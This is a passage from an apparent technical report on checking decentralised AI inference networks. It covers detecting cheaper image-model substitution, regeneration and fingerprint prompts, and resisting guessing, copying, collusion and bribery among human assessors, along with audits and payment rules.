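A lower score is better. If the classifier gave one number per image instead of 2,048, the formula would reduce to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$. The first term grows when the generated images are wrong on average. The second grows when they vary too much or too little, as when the model draws nearly the same bicycle for everyone.

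A single image has no covariance, so it has no FID. Small collections give unreliable values because the covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries to estimate. *SD3.5-Flash* used 30,000 images, and *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) used 10,000 prompts. A network could use FID to review a provider's work over a month, but not to settle the payment for one picture or identify which pictures were bad.

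FID also depends on what customers request. If they ask mostly for cartoons, even an honest provider's images will be far from a collection of photographs. The checker could replace the photographs with a reference model's images for the same prompts, but it would then be measuring resemblance to the claimed model instead of quality.

### Cheaper ways to make a picture

Most current image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Every step runs the network again, so the computation grows with the number of steps. *HADIS* (2025) timed the generation of 1024-pixel images on an Nvidia L40S graphics card. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large took about 27 seconds with 50 steps, and SDXL-Lightning took about half a second with two. A provider can save far more computation by cutting steps than by quantising the model.

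The crudest substitution is to run an older or smaller model. This should most affect scores for the picture's content, especially if the prompt asks for written words or several objects. But size is a poor guide to quality. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that in a ranking based on human votes, Z-Image-Turbo, with 6 billion parameters, scored 1025 and Qwen-Image, with 20 billion, scored 1008. The margins of error overlap, so people may not prefer either one.

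A distilled few-step model is harder to detect. Its developer trains it to produce in perhaps four steps what the original produces in 50. Besides the smaller and 8-bit versions that *LinCa* (2026) lists, FLUX.1-dev has an official few-step relative, FLUX.1-schnell. Preference scores once caught such models fairly well. In *K-Sort Eval* (2026), the four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 27.71, compared with 28.95 for the 40-step original. That drop of 1.24 was larger than the 0.90 that FLUX.1-dev lost when stored in a 4-bit format.

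Newer distillation can remove the gap or reverse it. *Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a four-step model with its base model, which runs the network 80 times per image. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the four-step model averaged 3.56 and the base model 3.41. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the scores were 4.15 and 4.09. The four-step model had also learned from a second teacher, a model with extra training that still scored higher than both. A provider that sold the base model could therefore deliver the four-step model and get a better score. FID does not reliably detect this swap either, since the lowest FID in *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025) belonged to a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.

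A checker may still be able to detect distilled models by their repetition. *One-Way Ticket* (2025) found that several of them tend to produce similar scenes and faces when given the same prompt again. A score for a single image can't detect this, so the checker would have to submit the same prompt several times and compare the images.

The provider can also run the genuine model for fewer steps than it promised. *x-Prediction Is All You Need* (2026) stopped 30-step runs early and decoded the unfinished images. ImageReward is very sensitive to the missing steps. It was negative after six steps and reached 95% of its full value only after 22 to 24. CLIPScore is much less sensitive. For SDXL, it rose only from 0.300 to 0.327 between the earliest and latest stopping points reported.

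Some checks of whether an image matches its prompt fail to detect that the model ran fewer steps. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) tests Z-Image-Turbo with two steps instead of the usual eight. The model's DPG-Bench score rose slightly, from 84.9 to 85.8, but its two scores for writing long texts in images fell from about 92 to 78 and 73.

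A provider can also save computation by switching off guidance. Guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt, usually by running the network twice per step, so omitting it roughly halves the computation. The drop in quality is easy to detect. *DiffusionNFT* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.63 on GenEval with guidance and 0.24 without it, and that its ImageReward score fell from 0.85 to -0.58. An honest provider that uses an unusual guidance setting could also score lower.

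Finally, a provider can generate a small image and enlarge it. CLIPScore shrinks every image to 224 pixels and FID shrinks it to 299, so both discard the fine detail that an enlarged 512-pixel image lacks. *SDXL-Lightning* therefore also computes FID on a 299-pixel patch from the centre of the full-size image. In its tests, SDXL-Turbo's 512-pixel images, enlarged to 1024, had a worse patch FID than SDXL's images (42.65 against 35.89). The CLIPScores were nearly the same, at 26.18 for SDXL-Turbo and 26.48 for SDXL on a 100-point scale. SDXL-Turbo also uses fewer steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of enlargement.

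A checker could test a single image by halving its size, enlarging it again and measuring how much it changed. A genuine 1024-pixel image should normally change more than one the provider had enlarged from a smaller size, although an upscaling model that invents plausible texture could defeat this test.

### How many images it takes

The sample-size formula for text scores works for images too. For a pass/fail measure like GenEval, the pass rates alone are enough to apply it. In *SeFi-Image* (2026), a model with 5 billion parameters scored 0.87 on GenEval and its four-step version scored 0.86. If each score is roughly the share of images that pass, detecting the fast version with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power takes

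$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.113 + 0.120)}{0.01^2} \approx 14{,}400$$

images from the provider and as many from a trusted copy. Rounding makes this very approximate, since the true gap could be almost zero or almost 0.02. Even a gap of 0.02 would take about 3,600 images. If the provider used the fast version for only one order in ten, a gap of 0.01 would take about 1.4 million.

An old model is much easier to detect. If the provider sold Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but ran SDXL, about 110 images would be enough to detect the substitution, based on the GenEval scores in the earlier table.

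For preference models, the calculation requires an assumption about how much scores vary from image to image. *L2P-DMD* (Wu et al.) tested DreamLite, a model small enough for phones. On HPSv3, the official 28-step version averaged 10.64 and the official four-step version 10.26. If the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting the four-step version would take about 770 images.

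In one case from the same experiments, no number of images would expose the cheaper model by its HPSv3 score, because it scored higher than the larger one. Wu and colleagues trained their own four-step DreamLite, with 0.39 billion parameters, using a 50-step FLUX.3 model with 5.6 billion parameters as the teacher. The small model scored 14.77 on HPSv3, and the teacher scored 11.91. On DPG-Bench, the teacher stayed slightly ahead, by 86.17 to 85.07. A network that based payments on HPSv3 would pay a provider more for replacing the large model with the small one.

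### Drawing the picture again

Open image models allow a more direct check. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, write the process as

$$x_0 = G_\theta(x_T, c)$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $G_\theta$ is the model and $x_0$ is the finished image. A number called the seed determines the noise, including any noise that the software adds along the way. A checker with the model's weights, the seed and the settings can therefore draw the picture again and compare the two.

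Each comparison checks a single picture, so mixing substituted pictures with honest ones protects a provider much less than it does against average scores. If a provider substitutes on one order in ten, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one substituted picture. Each check takes 27 seconds, so one graphics card can finish all 30 in under 15 minutes. The network should choose a fresh seed for each order so that the provider cannot reuse a stored picture.

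Language models can also reuse a seed, but a tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then change too. In an image, the same kind of difference usually changes the pixels only slightly. As Gensyn found with judge models, graphics processors do not always round the same way, so the checker has to accept a close match instead of an identical one. To decide what counts as close, it first needs to measure how much the outputs of honest machines differ.

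A loose tolerance could let distilled copies through, because their developers train them to imitate the original. In *Stabilizing, Scaling & Enhancing MeanFlow for Large-scale Diffusion Distillation* (2026), a distilled model's eight-step images were nearly indistinguishable by eye from the original's 50-step images. Regeneration can catch such a model only if its images differ from the original's by more than the original's own images differ between two graphics cards.

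The check also fails if the provider keeps any relevant setting secret. To make its runs repeatable, *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (2024) fixed the seed, image size, guidance, number of steps and scheduler, which determines how much noise each step removes. Some services also rewrite the customer's prompt. DALL-E 3 did this so readily that *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) began every prompt with a request to use it unchanged. *SDXL* (2023) noted that some of its competitors offered no way to set the seed. If the model is closed, only its owner or someone the owner authorises can regenerate the image.

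### Prompts that single out one model

Two methods try to identify a hidden image model from its pictures alone. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, first posted in October 2024 as TVN) searches for a few characters that, when added to the end of an ordinary prompt such as "A photo of a cat", make only the claimed model draw something else. In the paper's example, the claimed model draws an excavator while the other models still draw a cat.

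The search needs only ordinary access to a trusted copy of the model. It tries different prompt endings and uses CLIPScore to measure how far the images are from the original prompt. It favours endings whose characters act in combination, because Guo and colleagues found that these are less likely to work on other models. The checker then runs the finished prompt on the trusted copy and records the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A provider passes if its average score is within three standard deviations of that mean.

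Guo and colleagues tested four claimed models, with six others as additional possible substitutes. Accuracy was 93% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 90% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 98% for Hunyuan-DiT and 92% for DALL-E 3. The 98% may be too high, because accuracy for Hunyuan-DiT was about 88% in other experiments in the same paper. The search was limited to 300 queries and needed between 122 and 283 on average, depending on the model. On live services, the method matched Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Hunyuan-DiT on Hugging Face in ten of ten trials, and DALL-E 3 through the reseller software One-API in nine of ten.

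In *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (March 2026) proposed looking for prompts for which the claimed model's output varies between different subjects. They blended the encoded prompts for a corgi and a bagel in different proportions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 switched from corgis to bagels when the bagel's share was between 35% and 65%, while Dreamlike Photoreal switched between 60% and 75%. Within its range, each model sometimes draws a corgi and sometimes a bagel.

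The model's owner starts with an ordinary prompt and changes its ending until the subject of the picture changes. The boundary where the subject changes must lie between the encodings of the last prompt that kept the subject and the first that lost it. The owner locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between those encodings, then searches for an ending whose encoding is close to that point. This method requires the model's weights, while *VerifyPrompt* does not.

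A customer can then order ten pictures with the finished prompt. A vision-language model decides whether each one shows the original subject. If $r$ is the share that do not, the consistency score is

$$C = |2r - 1|$$

An even split gives a score of 0, and ten pictures of the same kind give a score of 1. The provider passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner recorded.

Zhao and colleagues tested five models against each other's prompts and reported an average accuracy of 0.96, or 24 correct verdicts out of 25. The original TVN scored 0.60 in the same test. But only five of the 25 pairings involved the genuine model, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms. The pass rule also looks harsh. If the genuine model is equally likely to draw either subject and the owner happened to record a split of six to four, a fresh set of ten pictures from the same model would fail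 34% of the time.

Both methods test which model made an image, not how good the image is. The genuine model passes *VerifyPrompt* by drawing an excavator when the customer asked for a cat, so a better model that draws the cat fails. The odd endings also make the prompts easy to spot. Guo and colleagues showed that a simple check for unnatural text caught all ten of their special prompts and wrongly flagged one of ten ordinary ones. A dishonest provider could use such a check to send suspicious prompts to the genuine model.

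Huang and colleagues avoid strange wording by using ordinary prompts from the model's training data that make it draw nearly the same picture every time. Their test takes 16 queries, four for each of four prompts. They designed it to help owners recognise stolen models, so they made it work even after quantisation or further training. A quantised copy would therefore pass, which is a drawback for a customer who paid for the full-precision original.

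| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Quick score for one answer | Small trained judge | CLIPScore or a preference model |
| Check of specific content | Unit tests or an answer key | Questions about the picture, or an object detector |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Works if the scorer can handle paraphrase | Pixel comparison fails unless the seed and settings match |
| Substitute that quality scores may miss | Good quantised copy or close sibling | Distilled few-step model |
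| Running the claimed model again | A rounding difference can change the rest of the answer | Usually gives a close match if the weights, seed and settings are known |

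## Assessors who guess, copy or collude

A quality measure works only if the assessors run it and report the result. An assessor can save effort by making up a score or copying someone else's, and a provider can pay an assessor to inflate the provider's score. To prevent this, PQML relies mainly on paying assessors more the closer their scores are to the average.

### What a guess earns

The $k$ assessors who score an answer divide a fixed pot of money. If assessor $i$ reports the score $s_i$ and the average is $\bar{s}$, its share of the pot is

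$$h_i = \frac{e^{-\beta (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta (s_j - \bar{s})^2}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the rule penalises distance from the average. Honest assessors all report the same score, so each gets $1/k$. In the bread dough example, two assessors reported 7.8 and a third made up 6.6. With $\beta = 1$, the honest assessors get 38% each and the guesser gets 24%.

Zhang and colleagues try to prove in their Theorem 2 that a guesser's expected share falls below any chosen amount $\epsilon$ if $\beta$ is small enough. In fact, $\beta$ has to be large to penalise guessing, because as $\beta$ approaches zero, every exponential in the formula approaches 1 and every assessor gets $1/k$ whatever it reports. The last line of the proof omits a minus sign, and for any $\epsilon$ below $1/k$ it requires a negative $\beta$, which would pay assessors more for straying from the average.

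Restoring the sign does not fix the theorem, because an earlier step is also wrong. The proof replaces the guesser's varying squared error with its average, and cites Jensen's inequality to claim that the guesser earns no more than this average error would earn. Jensen's inequality compares the average of a function with the function's value at the average, and its direction depends on which way the function curves. Here the function that converts squared error into earnings is convex (it curves upwards), so the guesser earns at least as much as the average error would earn, since a close guess gets almost a full share and a very bad one cannot get less than zero.

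A lazy assessor does best by always reporting the usual average score. Its mean squared error then equals the variance of the honest scores, which was about 0.2 in the PQML test. With $k = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula in the proof gives this guesser

$$\frac{e^{-0.2}}{e^{-0.2} + 2} = 0.29$$

of the pot, compared with 0.33 for honest work. Even this overstates the penalty, because a guess also pulls the average towards itself and away from the honest scores. If a guess differs by $d$ from the other $k-1$ scores, and those are identical, the guesser's share is really

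$$h = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)\,e^{\beta d^2 (k-2)/k}}$$

which comes to 0.32 in this example. With only two assessors, the exponent is zero and they split the pot equally however far apart their scores are. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a committee of two.

A larger $\beta$ helps. At $\beta = 34$, a guess with a squared error of exactly 0.2 gets 5% of the pot. But if the guesser's errors follow a normal distribution with that mean square, the guesses that land close raise the average share to about 16%, almost half of what an honest assessor would get. Such a high $\beta$ would also penalize honest assessors in a network where assessors use different scorers. One who differed from the other two by half a point would get only 3%.

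Theorem 2 guarantees more than a network needs, though. Honest work is worthwhile as long as guessing loses more pay than it saves in computing costs. At $\beta = 1$, guessing loses about 1.5% of the pot. A single run of a cross-encoder may well cost less than that, but a run of a large judge model might not.

PQML's rule of paying only the first $k$ assessors to finish changes this calculation. Suppose four equally fast assessors compete for three places. If all are honest, each gets 0.25 of the pot on average. If one guesses, it can always finish first, and with $\beta = 1$ it gets 0.32 every time. It then earns more than it would by working honestly and also saves the computation. With $\beta = 34$, the guesser would get only 0.16, so honest work would pay better.

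### Copying

PQML's assessors encrypt their scores to prevent copying, but a lazy assessor can copy another's encrypted score from the shared file without reading it and post it as its own. When the other assessor publishes its key, the copier publishes the same key. Both entries then decrypt to the same score, and the copier collects a full share. Zhang and colleagues describe no check that would stop this.

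The remedy is to bind each hidden score to its sender. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) described a way to do this a decade before PQML, in a scheme for strangers to report facts such as exchange rates to a blockchain. Each participant first submits a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the value combined with their address. They later reveal the value, and the network checks that the value and address reproduce the hash. A copied hash fails this check because the copier has a different address.

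A hash can still reveal a score if there are few possible scores. A scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 has only 1,001, so anyone could hash each one with the sender's address and look for a match. The scheme in Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) prevents this by adding a random number to the input, along with the sender's digital signature.

Assessors can also copy old scores. Bittensor's overall ratings of providers often change slowly. Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, found that some assessors on the live network copied earlier ratings and could earn more than honest ones. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, the copier calculates the median of everyone's published ratings, weighted by stake. This median predicts the next consensus better than an honest assessor's own ratings do.

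Bittensor hides new ratings for a while so that copiers have only outdated ones. Opentensor tested this by adding a simulated copier, with 5% of the stake, to historical data from 30 subnets. On 20 of them, a long enough delay, ranging from 1.2 to almost 23 hours, pushed the copier's earnings per unit of stake below the median assessor's. On the other 10, no delay in the simulation was long enough. Bittensor acknowledges that copying stays profitable if the ranking of providers hardly changes. PQML is less exposed to the copying of old ratings because its assessors score each answer separately, and a score for a different answer is little better than a guess.

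### Collusion within a committee

Colluding assessors are harder to deter than guessers because the provider can make up the pay they lose. Suppose a provider sells GPT-4 but runs Mixtral, whose answers average 7.59 on PQML's cross-encoder, compared with 7.89 for GPT-4. Five assessors score each answer, and the network takes the mean. If one of them adds 1.5 points, the consensus score rises by 0.30, which closes the gap and hides the substitution. With $\beta = 1$, this lie cuts the assessor's share of the pot from 20% to 6%, so a bribe of just over 14% of the pot would leave the assessor better off.

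The table shows how much colluders can raise the consensus score under different rules if each adds 1.5 points. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the five scores and averages the rest.

| Colluders out of five | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The median is robust to one or two colluders, but three control it. The honest assessors then lose pay. If shares depend on distance from the median and $\beta = 1$, each of the two honest assessors gets 3% of the pot and each colluder gets 31%. An assessor who expects colluders to hold a majority would earn more by joining them.

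Three colluders can hide Mixtral by adding only 0.3 points each. To prevent small distortions like this, Buterin suggested either rounding the reported values or defining them so precisely that honest reports match exactly. Rounding would not work, because the averages for GPT-4 and Mixtral both round to 8. PQML already defines its scores precisely, since anyone can run the cross-encoder and get the correct score. But its consensus rule only compares the assessors with each other, so it cannot be used to determine which side of a disagreement is honest.

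If the network draws five assessors at random from a large pool, and a fraction $f$ of the pool is colluding, the colluders hold a majority with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} f^j (1-f)^{5-j}$$

The chance that colluders form a majority of a five-member committee is 5.8% if they are a fifth of the pool and 21% if they are a third. With committees of 15, the figures fall to 0.4% and 8.8%. Larger committees reduce this risk only while most of the pool is honest, and they increase it if colluders are more than half.

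The network should also wait until the provider has submitted its answer before drawing the committee. A provider that knows the committee in advance can run the cheaper model only when its accomplices hold a majority. If a third of the pool colluded, it could use that model for about a fifth of the queries without lowering its scores.

PQML uses a queue instead of a random draw, which makes collusion easier. Someone who registers five assessors in a row gets five neighbouring places in the queue. If the network takes five at a time and all of them advance at the same rate, those five will be spread over at most two committees, so at least three will serve together and control the median. Those three then return to the back of the queue together, so they will often serve together again.

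### Fake identities

These calculations count registered assessors, but one person can register many times, which is known as a Sybil attack. In a network with 100 honest assessors, someone who adds 25 fake ones controls a fifth of the pool, and someone who adds 50 controls a third. A provider can also register fake assessors and use them to score its own answers.

Fake identities take little computation to run. Because PQML's scorer always gives the same answer the same score, one machine can run it once and report the score under every identity. Even if the owner reports honestly, the network pays several times for a single check.

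The usual defence is to tie influence to something expensive. Buterin's SchellingCoin has no protection of its own and assumes that the network will require computing work or stake. If votes are proportional to stake, splitting a stake among 50 names gives no more votes than keeping it under one, although a rich attacker can still buy influence.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving each assessor its own $\beta$ to reflect its stake or reputation. They write that this would favour assessors with higher values, but under their formula, the assessor with the highest $\beta$ gets the smallest share among those equally far from the average.

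### DGrid's simulated attacks

In January 2026, Tian and colleagues simulated dishonest assessors for DGrid AI. They used 2,000 stored answers and treated each of their five small scorers as an assessor. In each round, the simulation drew one answer and three of the five assessors, combined the assessors' scores and calculated everyone's pay. Each configuration ran for 5,000 rounds.

The median matched F1 better than the mean on these answers because one bad scorer did not distort it, but that does not show that it can withstand deliberately false scores.

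The simulation tested this with four attacks. Malicious assessors added random noise to their scores, raised every score (boosting), lowered every score (sabotage), or occasionally made a larger change in a random direction. The table shows how much providers' average pay changed when 80% of the assessors were malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Mean weighted by trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | -1.1% | -0.5% | -1.1% |
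| Occasional larger changes | -2.2% | -0.8% | -2.2% |
| Sabotage | -52.1% | -57.2% | -52.2% |
| Boosting | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median reduced the effect of the random attacks but made boosting and sabotage worse. With four malicious assessors out of five, every committee of three contained at least two of them, so they always controlled the median. Under the mean, the honest assessor's score still had some effect whenever that assessor was on the committee. The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median, because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one.

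No rule that trusts the majority can work when 80% of the assessors are lying. Two malicious assessors out of five, who would hold a majority in 30% of committees, would be a more useful case for choosing a rule.

The last column of the table uses trust weights, which Tian and colleagues intended to reduce the influence of unreliable assessors over time. If an assessor's score $s$ differs from the consensus $c$, its weight $w$ changes to

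$$w\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(0.5 - d)\bigr), \qquad d = \frac{|s - c|}{10}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight falls only if $d$ is above 0.5, which means the score is more than five points off on a ten-point scale. An assessor who lies by 1.5 points gains trust, though more slowly than one who matches the consensus, until both reach the maximum weight. The DeBERTa scorer was 2.1 points from the consensus on average, so it would also tend to gain trust, even though its scores correlated negatively with F1. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that weights can drift up to the maximum, which helps explain why the trust-weighted results are almost identical to those for the plain mean.

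The simulation also leaves out collusion between providers and assessors, the kind that matters most for model substitution, although Tian and colleagues warn that boosting could encourage it. The malicious assessors change scores, but no provider changes its answers, and boosting helps whichever provider comes up. In a real conspiracy, the provider would switch to a cheaper model and its accomplices would raise only that provider's scores. They could build up trust by scoring everyone else honestly.

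### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the truth

PQML and DGrid's mechanism both pay assessors for agreeing with each other because the network has no true score to compare their scores with. Economists have studied the same problem in product reviews, where paying for agreement can discourage people from reporting unusual opinions.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example with a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. Raters form a favourable impression of a good product 85% of the time and of a poor one 45% of the time. When a rater forms an unfavourable impression, there is still a 54% chance that the next rater's will be favourable. If she is paid only for matching the next rater, she does better to report a favourable impression.

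Their solution, peer prediction, pays her for what her report predicts about the next rater. The system uses her report to calculate the probability of each report the other rater might make. It then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to the report the other rater actually made:

$$\text{payment} = \ln P(\text{other's report} \mid \text{own report})$$

If she honestly reports an unfavourable impression, the system predicts a favourable report with probability 0.54, and her expected payment is -0.69. If she lies, it predicts one with probability 0.71, and her expected payment is -0.75. She loses less by being honest, and the system can add a constant to make the payments positive. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to change strategy.

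Assessors in PQML don't face this dilemma, because honest scores from the same cross-encoder always match. If assessors used different judge models, they would face it, and peer prediction would need reliable estimates of how often each judge approves good and bad answers. A network without true scores would struggle to get these estimates.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids the need for such estimates by also asking people to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If assessors expect 10% of the group to call a summary bad and 20% do, "bad" earns a high score even though it is a minority view. The original version needs a very large group to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, so it does not suit a committee of five. Researchers have since developed versions for small groups.

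All these methods also have equilibria in which nobody does any work. If every PQML assessor always reports 7.8, each gets $1/k$ of the pot, and none can earn more by running the scorer. Newer forms of peer prediction address this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. They estimate that agreement by comparing one assessor's report on an answer with another's report on a different answer. Assessors who always report 7.8 agree just as much on different answers as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

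*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that assessors can get around this by agreeing to score something easy to observe. Students grading each other's essays could base the grades on length or spelling. Assessors on a PoQ network could count words instead of running a large judge model. Their scores would vary from answer to answer and still match each other's, as honest scores would.

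Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the reports can prevent this in every setting, unless its designer already knows how honest reports are distributed. If the low-effort signal has the same statistical pattern as the honest one, the rule must pay the same for both, so assessors prefer the low-effort one. Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

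Agreement between scorers is also poor evidence of quality in DGrid AI's own data. In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, agreement correlated with F1 at -0.55 on questions and 0.19 on summaries, so a network that rewarded agreement on questions would have tended to reward worse answers.

### A bribe that may never have to be paid

Collusion normally costs the provider money, because it has to pay its accomplices. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that costs nothing if it succeeds. Suppose assessors vote on whether an answer is good, and everyone who votes with the majority earns $P$. The answer is bad. The provider promises to pay slightly more than $P$, or $P + \epsilon$, to anyone who votes "good" and ends up in the minority. The payoffs to one assessor are then:

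| | Votes "bad" (honest) | Votes "good" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "bad" | $P$ | $P + \epsilon$ |
| Most others vote "good" | 0 | $P$ |

Voting "good" pays more whatever the others do. If the assessors care only about money, they all vote "good", and the provider owes nothing because nobody is in the minority. The promise has to be credible, but a program on a blockchain can hold the money and pay it automatically. PQML makes this easier by publishing every assessor's score. The provider needs little money in reserve, since at most two of five assessors can be in the minority.

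One remedy is to require a large deposit from assessors and take it from those who vote with the minority, with larger penalties when the vote is close. The bribe then has to cover the deposit as well as the lost reward. If the deposit is 1,000 times $P$, the provider needs about 1,000 times as much money to make a credible promise, but the provider still pays nothing if the attack succeeds. Buterin also considered letting each round of voting decide who deserved payment in the previous round. An attacker would then have to corrupt every future round, but a single corrupted round far in the future could undo the incentives in all the earlier ones.

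The attack may be less dangerous in practice than in theory. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has survived despite a similar weakness, perhaps because enough participants are honest for reasons other than money. There is less reason to expect this in a PoQ network, because its assessors are strangers and a bribe for one routine answer may attract little attention.

### Audits, planted queries and deposits

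Guessing, collusion and bribery all become riskier if the network sometimes compares a score with one it trusts. Gao and colleagues propose a simple scheme in which the network checks each report with probability $p$ and otherwise pays a fixed amount. If honest work costs an assessor $c$ and earns $G$ more than a lazy report when the network checks it, honest work is worthwhile as long as

$$p\,G > c$$

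If $G$ is 50 times $c$, checking just over 2% of reports is enough. Other assessors' reports don't affect the payment, so honest work is the best choice whatever they do.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, combining checks with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined requires at least as many checks as their simple scheme. This is because peer prediction has to get a whole group to abandon an agreement to do no work, while the simple scheme only has to persuade one assessor at a time to do the work.

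A network can make these checks by planting queries or by auditing real answers. A planted query comes with an answer whose score the network already knows. That score should normally come from the official scorer, because if it came from a human, an honest assessor would fail the test whenever the scorer was wrong. If assessors choose their own judge models, human verdicts are more useful because they also reward assessors for choosing better judges. Tian and colleagues similarly suggest occasional "anchor tasks" with stronger supervision.

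Planted queries can catch assessors who guess or who score by length. They are much weaker against collusion, because a colluder lies only about its accomplice's answers and can score every planted answer honestly. Hiding the provider's name may not help, since the provider can mark its answers with an agreed phrase.

Random audits of real answers can catch colluders. After the assessors have committed their scores for an answer, the auditor reruns the scorer on it and compares its score with theirs. If the auditor checks 1% of answers, a colluder who lies about 100 answers has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who lies about 300 has a 95% chance. Audits are simplest when the scorer always gives the same answer the same score. If a judge model's scores vary from run to run, the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a lie of 0.3 points may be detectable only by averaging over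 many audited answers.

The penalty must also offset the gains from lies that the audit misses. Opentensor points out that if the network tests a fraction $p$ of the work, the penalty should be on the order of $1/p$ times the gain from cheating. At an audit rate of 1%, this is about 100 times the gain from one lie. The network must hold at least that much as a deposit, since a stranger could otherwise abandon the account and return under a new name.

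Auditing 1% of answers adds little work to a network where five assessors already score every one. With that audit, a single assessor with a large enough deposit could even replace the five, which would cut the scorer's runs per answer from five to 1.01. But the network would then have to trust the auditor, and PoQ was designed to avoid trusting any single party. Gensyn's Verde could remove the need for that trust when others can rerun the scorer exactly, because anyone could then audit a score and challenge it.

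## Payment rules that make substitution unprofitable

A network does not have to catch a substitution if the provider would lose money by making it. Detection requires enough answers for a reliable verdict about one provider, whereas a payment rule only has to make low scores cost the provider enough that running the claimed model is the most profitable choice.

Let $T_H$ be the provider's average pay per answer when it runs the claimed model and $T_L$ its average pay when it runs the substitute. The two models cost $c_H$ and $c_L$ per answer. Honest work is at least as profitable as substitution if

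$$T_H - T_L \ge c_H - c_L$$

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model must expect to lose at least as much pay as it saves in cost. Under per-token pricing, the loss is zero for answers of equal length, so the provider keeps the whole saving. $T_H$ must also cover $c_H$, or honest providers will stay away. The network can make up any shortfall with a flat fee, which raises both average payments equally and so leaves the incentive unchanged.

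If a rule that pays for each answer separately makes a full swap unprofitable, it also makes swapping a random fraction of answers unprofitable. A provider that swaps a random tenth makes a tenth of the saving and takes a tenth of the loss. Detecting that provider would take about a hundred times as many answers as detecting a full swap. However, the loss has to exceed the saving for each kind of query the provider can recognise. Kaplan's 3-bit copy of Qwen lost far less on arithmetic than on hard problems, so a rule based on its average loss might not stop a provider from using it for arithmetic.

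### PQML's exponential rule

In PQML, Zhang and colleagues pay the provider

$$\text{pay} = F\,e^{-\alpha\,(U - \bar{s})}$$

where $F$ is the full fee, $U$ is the highest possible score, $\bar{s}$ is the consensus score, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly pay falls as the score drops. Their Theorem 1 states that once $\alpha$ is above some threshold, the provider will always choose "the most affordable model". The proof tries to show the opposite, that the provider will choose the costlier model, and this is clearly what they meant.

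The theorem is false for a fixed fee. The table shows the share of the fee that a provider would earn with GPT-4 and with Mixtral at their average cross-encoder scores, 7.89 and 7.59 out of 10.

| $\alpha$ | GPT-4 | Mixtral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.0% | 78.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.44 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The payment for either model is nearly the whole fee when $\alpha$ is close to zero and almost nothing when $\alpha$ is large. The difference between the two models' payments peaks at 4.9% of the full fee, near $\alpha = 0.44$, so a swap that saves more than that is profitable at every value of $\alpha$.

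The error lies in the threshold. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be at least

$$\frac{\log(e_H - e_L)}{c_H - c_L}$$

where $e_H$ and $e_L$ are the two models' expected scores. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, and every cross-encoder gap between GPT-4 and the other models in the PQML test is below 1. The formula therefore accepts any positive $\alpha$, and even $\alpha = 0$, which pays the full fee for every answer. It also leaves out the fee itself. And if somebody multiplied all the scores by ten, the gap of 0.30 would become 3.0 and the threshold would turn positive, although nothing about the models had changed.

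Zhang and colleagues' own charts contradict the theorem. They plotted the rewards of GPT-4 and Mixtral for several values of $\alpha$ and noted that "the reward difference diminishes" with a larger $\alpha$.

A network could make substitution unprofitable under this rule by raising the fee. At $\alpha = 0.44$, the fee for a perfect score would have to be about 20 times the saving, and an honest provider would earn about 8 times the saving on a typical answer. A larger $\alpha$ would lower the typical payment but make the fee for a perfect score impractically large. At $\alpha = 5$, that fee would be about 49,000 times the saving.

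The exponential also rewards erratic models. Because the curve bends upwards, a score above average adds more to the payment than a score equally far below average takes away. GPT-3.5 scored 0.01 points lower than GPT-4 on average, but its scores varied more. If the scores are roughly normal, GPT-3.5 earns more than GPT-4 for any $\alpha$ above about 0.17.
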